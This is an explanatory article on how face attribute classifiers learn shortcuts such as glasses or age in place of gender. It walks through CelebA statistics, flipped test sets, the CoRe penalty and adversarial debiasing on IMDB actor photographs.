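# Testing face classifiers with reversed gender correlations

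## How a face classifier can learn the wrong feature

A face attribute classifier is a program that takes a photograph of a face and answers a yes-or-no question about it, such as whether the person is smiling, has blond hair, or looks like a man. The attribute it is meant to recognise is called the target attribute. The classifier learns its rule from photographs labelled with the right answers. A training procedure adjusts the millions of numbers inside a neural network until the network's outputs match those labels.

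Some facial attributes tend to occur together. If most of the men in a training set wear glasses and most of the women do not, a network trained to tell men from women can get most of the answers right by detecting glasses. Glasses are then an incidental attribute, a feature that accompanies the target in the training photographs without defining it. Classifying people with glasses as men is a shortcut, a rule that works only while the association lasts. Gender can also be the misleading cue, as when a classifier for blond hair relies on gender because most blond people in its training photographs are women.

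To check whether a gender classifier relies on a shortcut, such as glasses, researchers train it on photographs in which mostly the men wear glasses, then test it on new photographs in which mostly the women do. The classifier should do about as well as before if it has learned to recognise men and women, but it should get most of the new faces wrong if it is detecting glasses.

### CelebA and its "Male" label

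Much of this work uses CelebA, which *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values* (2022) describes as the most-used research dataset for facial attributes. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2014) built it from internet photographs of celebrities in *Deep Learning Face Attributes in the Wild*. According to the official page, MMLAB's *Large-scale CelebFaces Attributes (CelebA) Dataset*, it has 202,599 images of 10,177 people, about twenty each, and every image is labelled with 40 yes/no attributes. The licence allows only non-commercial research.

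Liu and colleagues divided the dataset by person, with 8,000 people for the main training, 1,000 for a second training stage and 1,000 for testing, so nobody in the test images appears in the training images.

One of CelebA's 40 attributes is "Male". Ramaswamy, Kim and Russakovsky (2020), in *Fair Attribute Classification through Latent Space De-biasing*, could not tell whether it refers to sex assigned at birth, gender identity or gender expression. They settled on perceived gender because a labelling company had assigned the labels. Park and He (2026) audited all 202,599 images for *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* and also read the label as perceived gender. They add that the documentation gives little information about who applied it, how ambiguous faces were handled, or how consistent the labellers were. For a CelebA image, "man" and "woman" therefore mean that a stranger judged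 the photograph and chose yes or no for "Male". A classifier that predicts the label well has learned to reproduce that judgement, including any errors.

The judgement of gender may also have affected other labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues looked through sets of images and found that "Young" seems to mean different things for men and women, since some men with the label look older than some women without it. They saw no such dependence for glasses, blond hair or smiling, though these attributes can still be far more common in one gender than the other.

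*SWORDBENCH* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for removing concepts from image models, lists 162,770 images in the training part of CelebA, of which 68,261 (41.9%) have the "Male" label. The table combines its attribute counts with the gender share that Ramaswamy and colleagues report for smiling and the number of blond men given in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). For make-up, Park and He report correlations with "Male" of −0.667 (heavy make-up) and −0.789 (lipstick), where −1 would mean that every image has exactly one of the two labels. The make-up shares in the table are calculated from these figures and are approximate. All percentages are of images, not people.

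| Attribute | Training images with it | Men among them | Men who have it | Women who have it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moustache | 6,642 | 99.96% | 9.7% | under 0.01% |
| Goatee | 10,337 | 99.90% | 15.1% | 0.01% |
| Stubble | 18,177 | 99.91% | 26.6% | 0.02% |
| Grey hair | 6,896 | 85.1% | 8.6% | 1.1% |
| Glasses | 10,521 | 79.4% | 12.2% | 2.3% |
| Smiling | 78,080 | 35% | 40% | 54% |
| Young | 126,788 | 34.1% | 63.3% | 88.4% |
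| Blond hair | 24,267 | 5.7% | 2.0% | 24.2% |
| Lipstick | 76,437 | about 0.6% | about 0.6% | about 80% |
| Heavy make-up | 62,555 | about 0.3% | about 0.3% | about 66% |

In CelebA, four in five images with glasses show a man, but only one man in eight wears them, so the absence of glasses is weak evidence of gender. Guessing gender from glasses alone would be right on about 62% of the training images, compared with 58% for calling every face a woman. This link is too weak for a classifier to use glasses in place of gender, so an experimenter who wants glasses to be a useful shortcut has to pick images that strengthen the association.

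Facial hair is almost perfectly correlated with gender, but the training set contains only about three women with a moustache and ten with a goatee, far too few for a test that reverses the correlation. It has about 2,165 women with glasses, which is enough for such a test.

### Why training rewards a shortcut

Standard training, which researchers also call empirical risk minimisation (ERM), makes the average error over all training images as small as possible. For a yes/no attribute the usual measure of error on one image is

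loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is the label (1 for yes, 0 for no) and p is the probability of "yes" that the network outputs. The loss is near zero when the network is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. The formula contains the label and the output and nothing else. It has no term for how the network arrived at p.

Suppose a network is trained to classify gender on equal numbers of men and women, where 95% of the men wear glasses and 95% of the women do not. A network that has learned nothing outputs 0.5 for every face, and its average loss is 0.69 (with natural logarithms). If it learns to detect only glasses, and outputs 0.95 for faces with glasses and 0.05 for faces without, its average loss falls to 0.20. The network can therefore achieve over 70% of the possible reduction in loss without using any feature that has to do with being a man or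 a woman.

The 5% of faces that break the pattern account for three quarters of the remaining loss, so training still pushes the network somewhat towards learning the target attribute. That push disappears when no faces break the pattern. How much a network relies on the shortcut depends partly on which of the two attributes it learns more easily.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trace the problem to learning in which any feature that reliably separates the classes in the given data is good enough. Their example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout. When the researchers removed the link between position and shape,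 its accuracy fell to chance because it had learned position.

At least three rules would have solved the original task: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). All three give the same answers on pictures with the same layout, so scores on those pictures can't show which rule a classifier learned. The expectation that it should use shape comes from the people who set the task, not from the training set.

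The usual test can miss a classifier that has learned the wrong feature. Engineers split one collection of images into a training set and a test set, so both contain the same associations. In CelebA, 6.5% of the images in each set show glasses. Liu and colleagues split the collection by person, which exposes a network that has memorised individual celebrities. But a network that has learned to treat glasses as a sign of a man still passes, because the new celebrities appear in the same sort of photographs. Geirhos and colleagues describe a similar medical case, in which a system that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, often from a metal token on the scan, and based its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

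### Four groups and three test sets

Two yes/no attributes divide the images into four groups, one for each combination. This bookkeeping, which *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* applied to CelebA in 2019 with blond hair as the target and gender as the incidental attribute, is now common; *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) defines groups in the same way. With gender as the target and glasses as the incidental attribute, a training set of 1,000 images at the strength used above would contain:

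- 475 men with glasses and 475 women without glasses, the aligned images, which follow the association;
- 25 men without glasses and 25 women with glasses, the conflicting images, which go against it.

The share of aligned images, here 95%, measures the correlation strength. A training set with no conflicting images at all has complete correlation.

The same four groups can be combined into three kinds of test set, all made of images the network has not seen. A matched test set keeps the association of the training set, so 95% of its images are aligned. In a balanced test set, the target and incidental attributes are unrelated. The simplest version has equal numbers from each group, so half the images are aligned. A flipped test set reverses the association, so most of the women wear glasses and most of the men do not. With a full reversal, only 5% of the images are aligned.

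One line of arithmetic connects the scores:

accuracy on a test set = (share of aligned images × accuracy on them) + (share of conflicting images × accuracy on them).

A classifier that uses only glasses is right on every aligned image and wrong on every conflicting one. It scores 0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 0% = 95% on the matched set, and the same calculation gives 50% and 5% on the other two sets. The table adds two invented classifiers. One ignores glasses and recognises gender correctly in 90% of both aligned and conflicting images. The other uses both cues and is right on 98% of aligned images and 60% of conflicting ones.

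| Classifier | Matched set (95% aligned) | Balanced set (50% aligned) | Flipped set (5% aligned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only glasses | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| Ignores glasses | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Uses both | 96.1% | 79% | 61.9% |

The classifier that does the intended job scores lowest on the matched set, so an engineer who saw only those results would discard it.

The flipped set is more informative than the balanced one when a classifier does very badly. A score of 50% on the balanced set could come from a classifier that relies only on a shortcut or from one that has learned nothing and guesses. Guessing also gives about 50% on the flipped set, so a score far below that means the classifier is following a cue that now predicts the wrong label.

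With shares of 95% and 5%, the matched score minus the flipped score equals 0.9 times the difference between accuracy on aligned images and accuracy on conflicting images. For the classifier that uses both cues, the score drops by 34.2 points. Dividing that by 0.9 gives 38 points, the difference between its 98% accuracy on aligned images and its 60% accuracy on conflicting ones.

In practice, a classifier that ignores the shortcut gets similar but not identical scores on all three sets, because chance can move a 90% score on 1,000 images by a point or so. The aligned and conflicting images also each include two groups. If women with glasses are harder to classify than men without them, a test set with more of those women will give a lower score even if the share of aligned images is the same. Careful studies therefore report the four groups separately or keep them in fixed proportions.

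### Who gets the wrong answers

When a classifier with 95% accuracy uses only glasses to predict gender, all its errors fall on people who do not fit the pattern. It labels a woman as a man in every photograph in which she wears glasses, and it labels every man without glasses as a woman. The accuracy figure alone could suggest that the errors are occasional and could affect anyone.

Errors measured on CelebA follow the same pattern, though less completely. *Out of Spuriousity* (2024) reports accuracy by group for a network trained in the standard way to predict blond hair. Hair colour is the target and gender the incidental attribute, so the aligned groups are blond women and men who are not blond. The network classified 98.9% of both groups correctly, but only 78.5% of women who are not blond and 50.2% of blond men, which is about chance. Its average accuracy was 89.4%.

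Rarity alone does not explain this. *Just Train Twice* (2021) counts both conflicting groups as minorities, but by the figures above, women who are not blond are the largest group, with about 71,600 training images. The classifier still does worse on them than on blond women, who have about 22,900. Blond men both conflict with the association and are very rare, with 1,387 images, or 0.85% of the training set.

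Blond men are such a small group that misclassifying all of them would lower average accuracy by less than one percentage point on a test set with the same proportions. Many studies therefore report worst-group accuracy, which is the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups. For this network, it is 50.2%.

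## Gender and glasses in CelebA

So far, the classifier that treats glasses as a sign of a man has been an invented example. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen (2017), two statisticians at ETH Zurich, trained a real one in *Conditional Variance Penalties and Domain Shift Robustness*. Their network learned to predict gender from CelebA images in which mostly the men wear glasses, and they then tested it on images in which only the women do. Gender is the target attribute and glasses are the incidental one. They published the final version of the paper in *Machine Learning* in 2021.

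*Real-time Convolutional Neural Networks for Emotion and Gender Classification* (2017) also remarks that glasses can interfere with gender classification, possibly because most people with glasses in its training data are labeled "man". This was a guess in a section on future work, but the Zurich experiment measured the effect.

### The training set and the two test sets

| Set | Images | Men | Women |
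|---|---|---|---|
| Training set | 16,982 | 8,491, mostly with glasses | 8,491, mostly without |
| Matched test set | 4,224 | 2,112, mostly with glasses | 2,112, mostly without |
| Flipped test set | 1,120 | 560, none with glasses | 560, all with glasses |

Because each set has as many men as women, a network gains nothing by calling most faces men or most faces women.

The paper describes the strength of the correlation only as "mostly", but its image counts narrow the possibilities. For a different experiment, the researchers balanced CelebA's test part and its validation part (images set aside for tuning) so that each had equal numbers of people with and without glasses. The balanced sets have 2,578 and 2,766 images. If the researchers kept every image with glasses, the rarer kind, the two parts contain 1,289 + 1,383 = 2,672 such images. The 2,112 men in the matched test set and the 560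 women in the flipped one also add up to 2,672. So it looks as if every man with glasses went into the matched set and every woman with glasses into the flipped set, which would mean the matched test set has no conflicting images.

The experiment needed 8,491 images of men for its training set, but CelebA's training part has only about 8,350 images of men with glasses. If all the images came from that part, at least about 140 of them show men without glasses, so at most about 98% of the images of men follow the association.

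The network is small. It takes an image of 64 by 48 pixels, passes it through four layers that detect local patterns, and ends with a layer that outputs a probability for each gender. The researchers trained it in the standard way and added a ridge penalty, a common technique that keeps the network's weights small by adding their squares to the loss. They trained every version five times on the same data and averaged the errors.

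The results also depend on 500 images in the training set that the researchers grouped by person, because the same celebrity appears more than once. They made six versions of the training set, each with 16,982 images, in which men account for 50%, 75%, 90%, 95%, 99% or 100% of these grouped images.

### From 2% error to 38.54%

With an even split of men and women among the same-person images, the network made errors on 2.00% of the matched test set and 38.54% of the flipped one. The flipped error rose to 43.41% when three quarters of the same-person images showed men and to 47.64% when nine tenths did, then levelled off at about 50%. The matched error stayed between 1.70% and 2.00% throughout. On the matched test set alone, all six networks would therefore look about equally good, although their errors on flipped images differ by more than eleven percentage points.

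Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen report this rise without explaining it. A likely cause is that the same-person images supply many of the conflicting examples, since they include people both with and without glasses. If all those people are men, the network may get almost no training on women with glasses, who make up half of the flipped test set.

The network classified all its training images correctly, including the conflicting ones. It must have memorised at least some of those, because it got more than a third of the new conflicting images wrong. Memorising conflicting images weakens their push towards the target attribute. Once a network has fitted those few images individually, they add almost nothing to the loss, so training does little to reduce the weight on glasses.

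### How to read an error between 2% and 100%

A network that used only glasses would misclassify every image in this fully flipped set, and one that ignored glasses would misclassify roughly 2%. This network's error is 38.54%, so it uses both the face and the glasses.

In the last step of its calculation, the network adds up the evidence into a score, called a logit. If positive scores mean "man", the probability of "man" is 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Suppose, with invented numbers, that glasses add 2 to the score and their absence subtracts 2. A woman whose face alone would score −3 scores −1 with glasses, so the network still classifies her correctly. A woman whose face alone would score −1 scores +1 with glasses, so the network labels her a man. Without glasses, she would score −3 and be classified correctly.

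If this explanation is right, the error rate with the correlation flipped is roughly the share of images in which the face gives weaker evidence of gender than the glasses do. In the real test, that was about 432 of 1,120 images, leaving 688 in which the face outweighed the misleading glasses.

An error of 50% on the flipped images means that glasses outweighed the face in about half of them. The network's predictions were not random, since it misclassified only about 2% of the matched test set.

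Chance can move a score on 1,120 images by a few points (a later section gives the calculation), far less than the 36.5 points between the two test sets. A bigger limitation is that the researchers report no network trained on images in which glasses and gender are unrelated. Such a network would probably misclassify more than 2% of the matched set, because it could not use glasses to decide ambiguous cases. It might also misclassify women with glasses more often than other women. So some of the 38.54% error rate on the flipped set may have nothing to do with the shortcut. The paper also gives only one figure for the whole flipped set, so it is unclear whether most of the errors were on women with glasses or on men without them.

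A more capable network reduced the problem but did not remove it. Inception V3 is a large image classifier already trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs. The researchers used its features for each face as input to logistic regression, a simple classifier that takes a weighted sum of its inputs. The resulting classifier misclassified 5.53% of the matched test set and 30.29% of the flipped one. The gap between the two error rates shrank from 36.5 to 24.8 percentage points, partly because the error on the matched set was higher than before.

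### Core and style features

Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen explain the failure with a causal model of how a photograph comes about. It divides whatever shapes the image into two kinds of features. Core features depend only on the class (here man or woman) and on who the person is. Style features also depend on chance and on outside influences that can change from one collection of photographs to another. Glasses, lighting, posture and image quality can all be style features. In simplified form:

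- core = a function of class and person
- style = a function of class, person and chance, plus an outside shift
- image = a function of core and style

Style is correlated with class in the training set, so a classifier trained in the standard way uses style to predict class. The test set, where this correlation is reversed, corresponds to a new external shift. A classifier that used only core features would keep its accuracy under any such shift, but the network receives only pixels, so nobody observes core and style features directly.

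Which features count as core depends on the task. The researchers ask whether grey is an essential part of an elephant, or whether a coloured elephant is still an elephant. Glasses are a style feature when the target is gender, but the core feature when the target is glasses. The training set doesn't determine which features are core, so someone has to choose them.

The model also assumes that the class helps to produce the image. The researchers point out that when a human labels an existing picture, the image comes before the label. CelebA's "Male" label seems to have been assigned this way, so the model fits it less naturally than it would fit a fact about the person.

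According to the model, two photographs of the same person share their core features, because they share a class and an identity, and differ only in style. If the network's score changes between the two, the network must be using a style feature. Comparing the scores can therefore reveal reliance on glasses even when nobody knows that glasses are the problem.

### CoRe step by step

The remedy is called conditional variance regularisation, or CoRe. It works as follows:

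1. Sort the training images into sets that share both the person and the class. Most sets contain a single image. In CelebA a person's gender label stays the same across the grouped images, so sorting by person is enough.
2. Compute the network's score for every image in a set, and the average score of the set.
3. Compute the variance within the set, which is the average squared distance of the scores from that average. A set with one image has a variance of zero.
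4. Average these variances over all the sets. This is the penalty.
5. Add the penalty, multiplied by a weight λ, to the usual loss, and train the network to make the sum small.

In symbols, with m sets, where set j has n_j images with scores f and an average score of mean_j:

penalty = (1/m) × Σ over sets j of [(1/n_j) × Σ over images in set j of (f − mean_j)²]

training objective = average loss + λ × penalty

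With λ = 0 this is standard training.

An invented example with 100 training images, half of them of men, shows how the penalty changes the outcome. Ninety-six people appear once, and all of them follow the association. One woman and one man each appear twice, once with glasses and once without. That makes 98 sets, with 98 aligned images and 2 conflicting ones. Two networks both give 3 points of evidence for the correct gender from the face, but one of them also adds 2 points for glasses and subtracts 2 for their absence.

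| | Uses face and glasses | Uses only the face |
|---|---|---|
| Score, woman without glasses | −5 | −3 |
| Score, same woman with glasses | −1 | −3 |
| Score, man with glasses | +5 | +3 |
| Score, same man without glasses | +1 | +3 |
| Variance for each of these two people | 4 | 0 |
| Penalty | (4 + 4)/98 = 0.082 | 0 |
| Average loss on all 100 images | 0.013 | 0.049 |
| Loss plus penalty, with λ = 1 | 0.094 | 0.049 |

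Both networks classify all 100 images correctly. Standard training favours the network that uses glasses because it is more confident on the 98 aligned images. With λ = 1, training favours the other network, solely because of the two people who appear twice. The switch happens at λ of about 0.44.

CoRe needs some people to be photographed both with and without glasses. If both photographs of the woman had shown her without glasses, and both photographs of the man had shown him with glasses, the variance would have been zero for either network and the penalty would have had no effect.

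The researchers prove a guarantee for a simpler case, logistic regression in which style features change the image linearly. If style can shift arbitrarily far, standard training has an unlimited worst-case loss in this case, while CoRe approaches the best achievable worst case as the training set and λ grow without limit. The proof requires that style varies among images of the same person, and that there are enough same-person images to cover every direction in which style can vary. A second proof, for small shifts and a version of CoRe that penalises the standard deviation of the loss, relates λ to the square root of the size of the expected shift. Neither proof covers a multilayer network with a feature that is either present or absent, such as glasses, so the evidence for CoRe on faces comes from the experiment.

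### What CoRe gained and what it cost

All figures in the table are percentages of test images that the 5-layer network got wrong.

| Men among the 500 same-person images | Standard, matched | Standard, flipped | CoRe, matched | CoRe, flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.00 | 38.54 | 5.85 | 24.07 |
| 75% | 1.98 | 43.41 | 6.99 | 27.05 |
| 90% | 2.00 | 47.64 | 7.74 | 30.63 |
| 95% | 1.89 | 48.96 | 9.35 | 29.57 |
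| 99% | 1.70 | 50.11 | 10.51 | 32.91 |
| 100% | 1.93 | 49.41 | 10.11 | 35.68 |

With an even split, CoRe cut the flipped error from 38.54% to 24.07%, or from about 432 wrong answers to 270. Both error rates have a standard error of about 0.8 points over the five runs, so luck in training does not explain the gain. The gain came from little extra information, since the same-person images make up only 3% of the training set.

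But CoRe almost tripled the matched error, from 2.00% to 5.85%. This is expected, because glasses help to classify images that follow the association, and a network that gives them less weight loses that help. If the matched test set is fully aligned, as its size suggests, CoRe makes fewer errors overall when more than about a fifth of the images are conflicting.

The network still relies on glasses when trained with CoRe, as its flipped error is about 18 points higher than its matched error. Two photographs of a celebrity usually differ in many ways besides glasses, so the penalty also acts on lighting, pose and expression. The network trains on batches of 120 images, and there are so few same-person images that some batches contain none, which the researchers say makes the optimisation harder.

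In the bottom rows of the table, the benefit shrinks and the matched error passes 10% as the share of men in the same-person images rises to 100%. Anyone who collects such images would therefore need to include people from both classes.

On the Inception V3 features, CoRe reduced the flipped error from 30.29% to 21.70%, with a much smaller increase in the matched error, from 5.53% to 5.85%.

Choosing the λ with the lowest error on matched images would tend to give zero, because the penalty raises that error. Heinze-Deml and Meinshausen suggest using the largest λ that does not yet raise the validation loss considerably, and they admit that this choice is somewhat subjective. In their gender experiment, though, a wide range of values brought a clear improvement.

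### Why two simpler penalties failed

To test whether a penalty on varying scores helps without information about who is in the pictures, the researchers tried two penalties that ignore identity. One penalises the variance of the scores among all men and among all women, and the other penalises the variance over all images. Neither did better than standard training on the flipped test set.

They do not explain why, but the invented example suggests a reason. Of its 50 women, 49 wear no glasses, so for the network that uses glasses, glasses cause a variance of only 0.31 in the women's scores. Faces differ much more from woman to woman. If the evidence from the face were 2 points above average for half the women and 2 points below for the rest, it would cause a variance of 4. A penalty on the variance within each gender would therefore mainly penalize use of the face, the evidence the network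 should be using. In the real experiment, this penalty (without the ridge penalty) lowered the error on the matched test set, which fits this explanation.

The overall variance has different flaws. Much of it comes from the distance between men's and women's scores, which a classifier needs to tell them apart. A network can also reduce the variance without changing any decision by shrinking every score. Halving all scores, for example, cuts the variance to a quarter.

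CoRe's penalty could also fall through shrinkage. The researchers checked this in another experiment, on detecting glasses with fewer than 300 training images of ten people. They measured the ratio of the variance within same-person sets to the variance between sets. A stronger ridge penalty lowered both variances but not the ratio. A stronger CoRe penalty lowered the ratio, so it was specifically reducing the variation between photographs of the same person.

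### Glasses as the target and JPEG quality as the cue

A companion test on CelebA uses glasses as the target attribute and image quality, rather than gender, as the incidental one. The researchers saved every training image with glasses again as a low-quality JPEG, a format that discards detail to save space, and left the images without glasses alone. They drew the quality settings at random around 30, with a standard deviation of 10. They treated the matched test set the same way. For the flipped test set, they compressed only the images without glasses.

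People can barely see the difference, but the standard network's error rate rose from 2% on the matched set to 65% on the flipped one. That is worse than guessing, so on most of the flipped images the traces of compression influenced the network's answer more than the glasses did.

This result is easier to interpret than the one on gender. To reverse the association between gender and glasses, the researchers had to use photographs of other people, who may have been harder to classify for other reasons. Here they could apply the incidental attribute, compression, to any image. Heavier compression might make glasses somewhat harder to detect, but it could hardly produce 65% errors unless the network was using quality as a cue. The strength of the cue also mattered. The standard network's results differed greatly between average qualities of 40 and 50, and the researchers suspect that at 50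 the compression no longer predicts the label well enough for the network to rely on it.

CoRe's 20,000 training images included 5,000 same-person images, all of people wearing glasses. The flipped error fell from 65% to 28%, and the matched error rose from 2% to 13%. The same-person images were then replaced with pairs made from a single photograph, in which the original and its copy differ only in compression, and CoRe's flipped error was 13%. The copies did not help standard training, because they all showed people with glasses and left the association between glasses and low quality in place.

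CoRe works better when the images in a set differ only in the feature that the network should ignore. But an engineer has to know what that feature is to make such sets. Grouping photographs of the same person doesn't require this knowledge, but it led to about twice as many errors in this test.

### Later work on gender and glasses

Little later work seems to have followed up this benchmark, and no other known study reuses its exact split. Some studies pair gender and glasses in other ways. *Modular Learning of Deep Causal Generative Models for High-dimensional Causal Inference* (2024) swaps the roles, making glasses the target and sex the misleading cue. It uses CelebA-HQ, a high-resolution dataset derived from CelebA, where the two have a correlation of 0.47, and changes the proportion of men and women between training and testing. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*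 (2025) finds a moderate association between glasses and the answer "man" in a gender classifier built on CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) and *Targeted Data Augmentation for bias mitigation* (2023) study gender classifiers and glasses by changing single images, a method that a later section covers.

Other studies that use CelebA often take hair colour as the target and gender as the incidental attribute, as in *Breaking Correlation Shift via Conditional Invariant Regularizer* (2022) and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026). This may be partly for convenience, since blond hair and gender are already strongly associated in CelebA, whereas a test with glasses requires someone to select the images. The 2026 benchmark *SwordBench* keeps "Male" as the target,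 but its results are averages over all 39 other attributes, of which glasses are only one. The error rates of 2.00% and 38.54% therefore still come from a single paper and a single small network.

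## Gender and age in photographs of film actors

In the glasses experiment, women with glasses may have been harder to classify regardless of what the network had learned. An experiment on film actors avoids this problem by using two opposite training sets. One contains only young women and older men, and the other contains only older women and young men. A network trained on either set can be tested on the other. Gender is the target attribute and age is the incidental one, although researchers have also used the same photographs for the reverse task.

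Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018) devised the two sets in *Turning a Blind Eye*. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) rebuilt them in *Learning Not to Learn*, in the form that most later work uses.

### The IMDB photographs and their labels

The IMDB face dataset has 460,723 face images of 20,284 celebrities, taken from the film website IMDb and each labelled with age and gender. The women in it tend to be younger than the men. Alvi and colleagues regard this difference as specific to the film business.

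Many of the labels are wrong. The dataset's creators assumed that a picture with a single face on an actor's profile page shows that actor, but it often shows a co-star, who is then labelled with the actor's gender and date of birth. They calculated age from the date of the photograph and the actor's date of birth, but some photographs are dated before the actor was born.

Alvi and colleagues ran 150,000 of the images through Microsoft's Azure face software. They discarded an image if the software's gender prediction didn't match the label or if its age estimate was more than ten years off, which left 60,000. A gender classifier trained and tested on the uncleaned images was 75% accurate, and one trained and tested on the cleaned images was 99% accurate. Correct labels probably explain most of that gain, but the filter also discards correctly labelled faces that the software gets wrong, and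 those are likely to be hard for other classifiers too.

Kim and colleagues cleaned the whole dataset in a similar way, using networks trained on Adience, another collection of faces. They kept the 112,340 images for which both labels matched the networks' estimates.

*Fair Pairs* (2024) relabelled a sample from the related IMDB-WIKI dataset by finding the actors named in each caption and looking up their gender and date of birth in Wikidata. In the resulting 6,123 images, of 3,430 men and 2,693 women, the women are still younger on average, so the age difference between the genders does not come from bad labels.

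### Two mirror-image training sets

Alvi and colleagues named their sets EB1 and EB2, for "extreme bias". They left a ten-year gap between young and old to exaggerate the difference. Kim and colleagues set aside 20% of their cleaned images for testing and sorted the rest as follows.

| Set | Women | Men | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EB1 | aged 0–29 | aged 40 or over | 36,004 |
| EB2 | aged 40 or over | aged 0–29 | 16,800 |
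| General test set | both age groups | both age groups | 13,129 |

Age and gender are completely correlated in each training set, so a rule based on age fits the set as well as a rule based on gender. EB1 and EB2 each serve as a fully flipped test set for a network trained on the other.

Kim and colleagues used ResNet-18, an image network already trained on ImageNet. After standard training on EB1, it correctly classified gender in 59.86% of the EB2 images and 84.42% of the general test set. After training on EB2, it scored 57.84% on EB1 and 69.75% on the general test set.

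A network that used only age would score 0% on the opposite set, so both networks must have learned some evidence of gender. They still misclassified about two in five images in that set, and their errors follow age. In the examples that Kim and colleagues show, the network trained on EB1 confidently labels both a young man and a young woman as women, while the network trained on EB2 labels both as men.

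### Why one network scores 15 points higher

On the general test set, the EB1 network did much better than the EB2 network. The makeup of the test set explains most of the difference, even though EB1 had more than twice as many training images.

Kim and colleagues do not report that mix. The calculation below assumes that it is the same as in the pool from which they made EB1 and EB2. In that pool, 36,004 of 52,804 images, or 68.2%, follow EB1's pattern. The general test set would then be 68.2% aligned for the EB1 network, but only 31.8% aligned for the EB2 network. The opposite training set supplies each network's accuracy on conflicting images, which leaves accuracy on aligned images (A) as the only unknown:

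- EB1 network: 84.42 = 0.682 × A + 0.318 × 59.86, so A is about 95.9%.
- EB2 network: 69.75 = 0.318 × A + 0.682 × 57.84, so A is about 95.3%.

With these accuracies, the two networks would score about 77.9% and 76.6% on a balanced test set. The mix of the test set therefore accounts for about 13 of the 14.7 points between their general scores, and the size of the training set can explain little of the difference.

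The same figures help with the problem that the glasses experiment left open. The EB2 network classifies about 95% of older women and young men correctly, so these faces are not especially hard to classify. The EB1 network classifies only 59.86% of the same kinds of faces correctly, so its training set must be responsible for most of the errors.

The 95% may somewhat overstate performance on people the classifier wasn't trained on. Kim and colleagues describe setting aside images rather than people, and the full dataset has about 23 images per celebrity, so some actors in the test set probably also appear in the training sets. CelebA's standard split avoids this overlap.

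### Alvi's confusion loss

Both remedies are meant to remove information about age from what the network passes to its gender classifier. Unlike CoRe, the penalty used in the glasses experiment, they require an age label for each image but not several photographs of the same person.

The network of Alvi and colleagues turns each face into 4,096 numbers, called features. One classifier predicts gender from these features. A second classifier uses the same features to predict age, in twelve bands. Training alternates between the two:

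1. Keep the features fixed and train the age classifier until it stops improving. Its accuracy now indicates how much the features reveal about age.
2. Keep the age classifier fixed. Adjust the features and the gender classifier to reduce the gender loss plus a confusion loss, which is lowest when the age classifier gives every age band the same probability.
3. Return to step 1, since the age classifier may be able to find other traces of age in the new features.

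With K age bands, and p_k as the probability that the age classifier gives to band k:

confusion loss = −(1/K) × Σ over bands k of log p_k

training objective in step 2 = gender loss + α × confusion loss

Alvi and colleagues set α to 0.1. If there were only two age bands, young and old, the confusion loss would be 1.52 when the age classifier was 95% sure of one band. It would fall to its minimum, 0.69, when the classifier gave each band 50%.

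The confusion loss is meant to make the age classifier undecided rather than wrong. A classifier that calls every young face old and every old face young is always wrong, but its features still contain all the information about age.

Alvi and colleagues tested their networks on images with equal numbers of men and women in each age band. The confusion loss raised gender accuracy from 70% to 86% for networks trained on EB1, and from 62% to 82% for those trained on EB2.

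### Kim's adversarial removal

Kim and colleagues start from mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

mutual information = uncertainty about age − uncertainty about age once the features are known

If young and old faces are equally common, the uncertainty about which group a face belongs to is 1 bit. If knowing the features makes the group 95% certain, 0.29 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information between the features and age is 0.71 bits. It is zero if the features give no information about age.

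The dataset fixes the first term, so training can only raise the second. Nobody can compute the second term exactly for a large network, and the method therefore uses an age predictor to estimate it. Training combines four elements:

1. The age predictor learns to predict age from the features.
2. The part of the network that produces the features receives the age predictor's corrections with their sign reversed. A change that would help to predict age becomes a change that makes it harder. This technique is known as gradient reversal.
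3. An additional term favours features for which the age predictor spreads its probabilities evenly over all ages.
4. The features and the gender classifier also learn to predict gender in the usual way.

The objective for the features is

gender loss − λ × (spread of the age predictor's output) − μ × (age predictor's loss),

where spread means entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty, and λ and μ are weights. The age predictor meanwhile tries to make its own loss small, so the two parts of the network work against each other. Researchers call such training adversarial.

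According to Kim and colleagues, the network first learns to predict gender from age. The age predictor then becomes good at its task, and the features start to lose information about age. By the end, the age predictor does badly because the features no longer contain enough of that information.

The method raised gender accuracy on EB2 from 59.86% to 68.00% after training on EB1, and on EB1 from 57.84% to 64.18% after training on EB2. The general scores rose to 86.66% and 74.50%, respectively. Under the same assumption about the test mix, accuracy on aligned images stayed at 95% to 97%, so the gains came almost entirely from conflicting images. Errors remained far more common on the flipped sets, at 32% and 36%.

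### Sixteen points or one

Kim and colleagues also re-implemented Alvi's method and tested it on their own sets. On the general test set, it gained only 1.1 points after training on EB1 and 0.2 points after training on EB2. Alvi and colleagues had reported gains of 16 and 20 points on their own balanced set.

The different test sets explain only part of this. If accuracy on aligned images stays the same, a gain of 16 points on a set that is half conflicting images requires a gain of about 32 points on those images. The re-implementation gained 3.9 points on EB2 and lost half a point on EB1.

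The network's earlier training is a likelier reason. Alvi and colleagues started from a network trained on a large collection of faces and kept its lower layers unchanged. Its features contained a lot of information about gender whatever the task. When they trained it to judge which way a head was turned, a classifier could predict gender from the features with 99% accuracy. Their network may therefore have been able to recognise men and women of all ages before it was trained on EB1, so that the confusion loss only had to reduce its reliance on age. A network trained on ImageNet has had much less training on faces.

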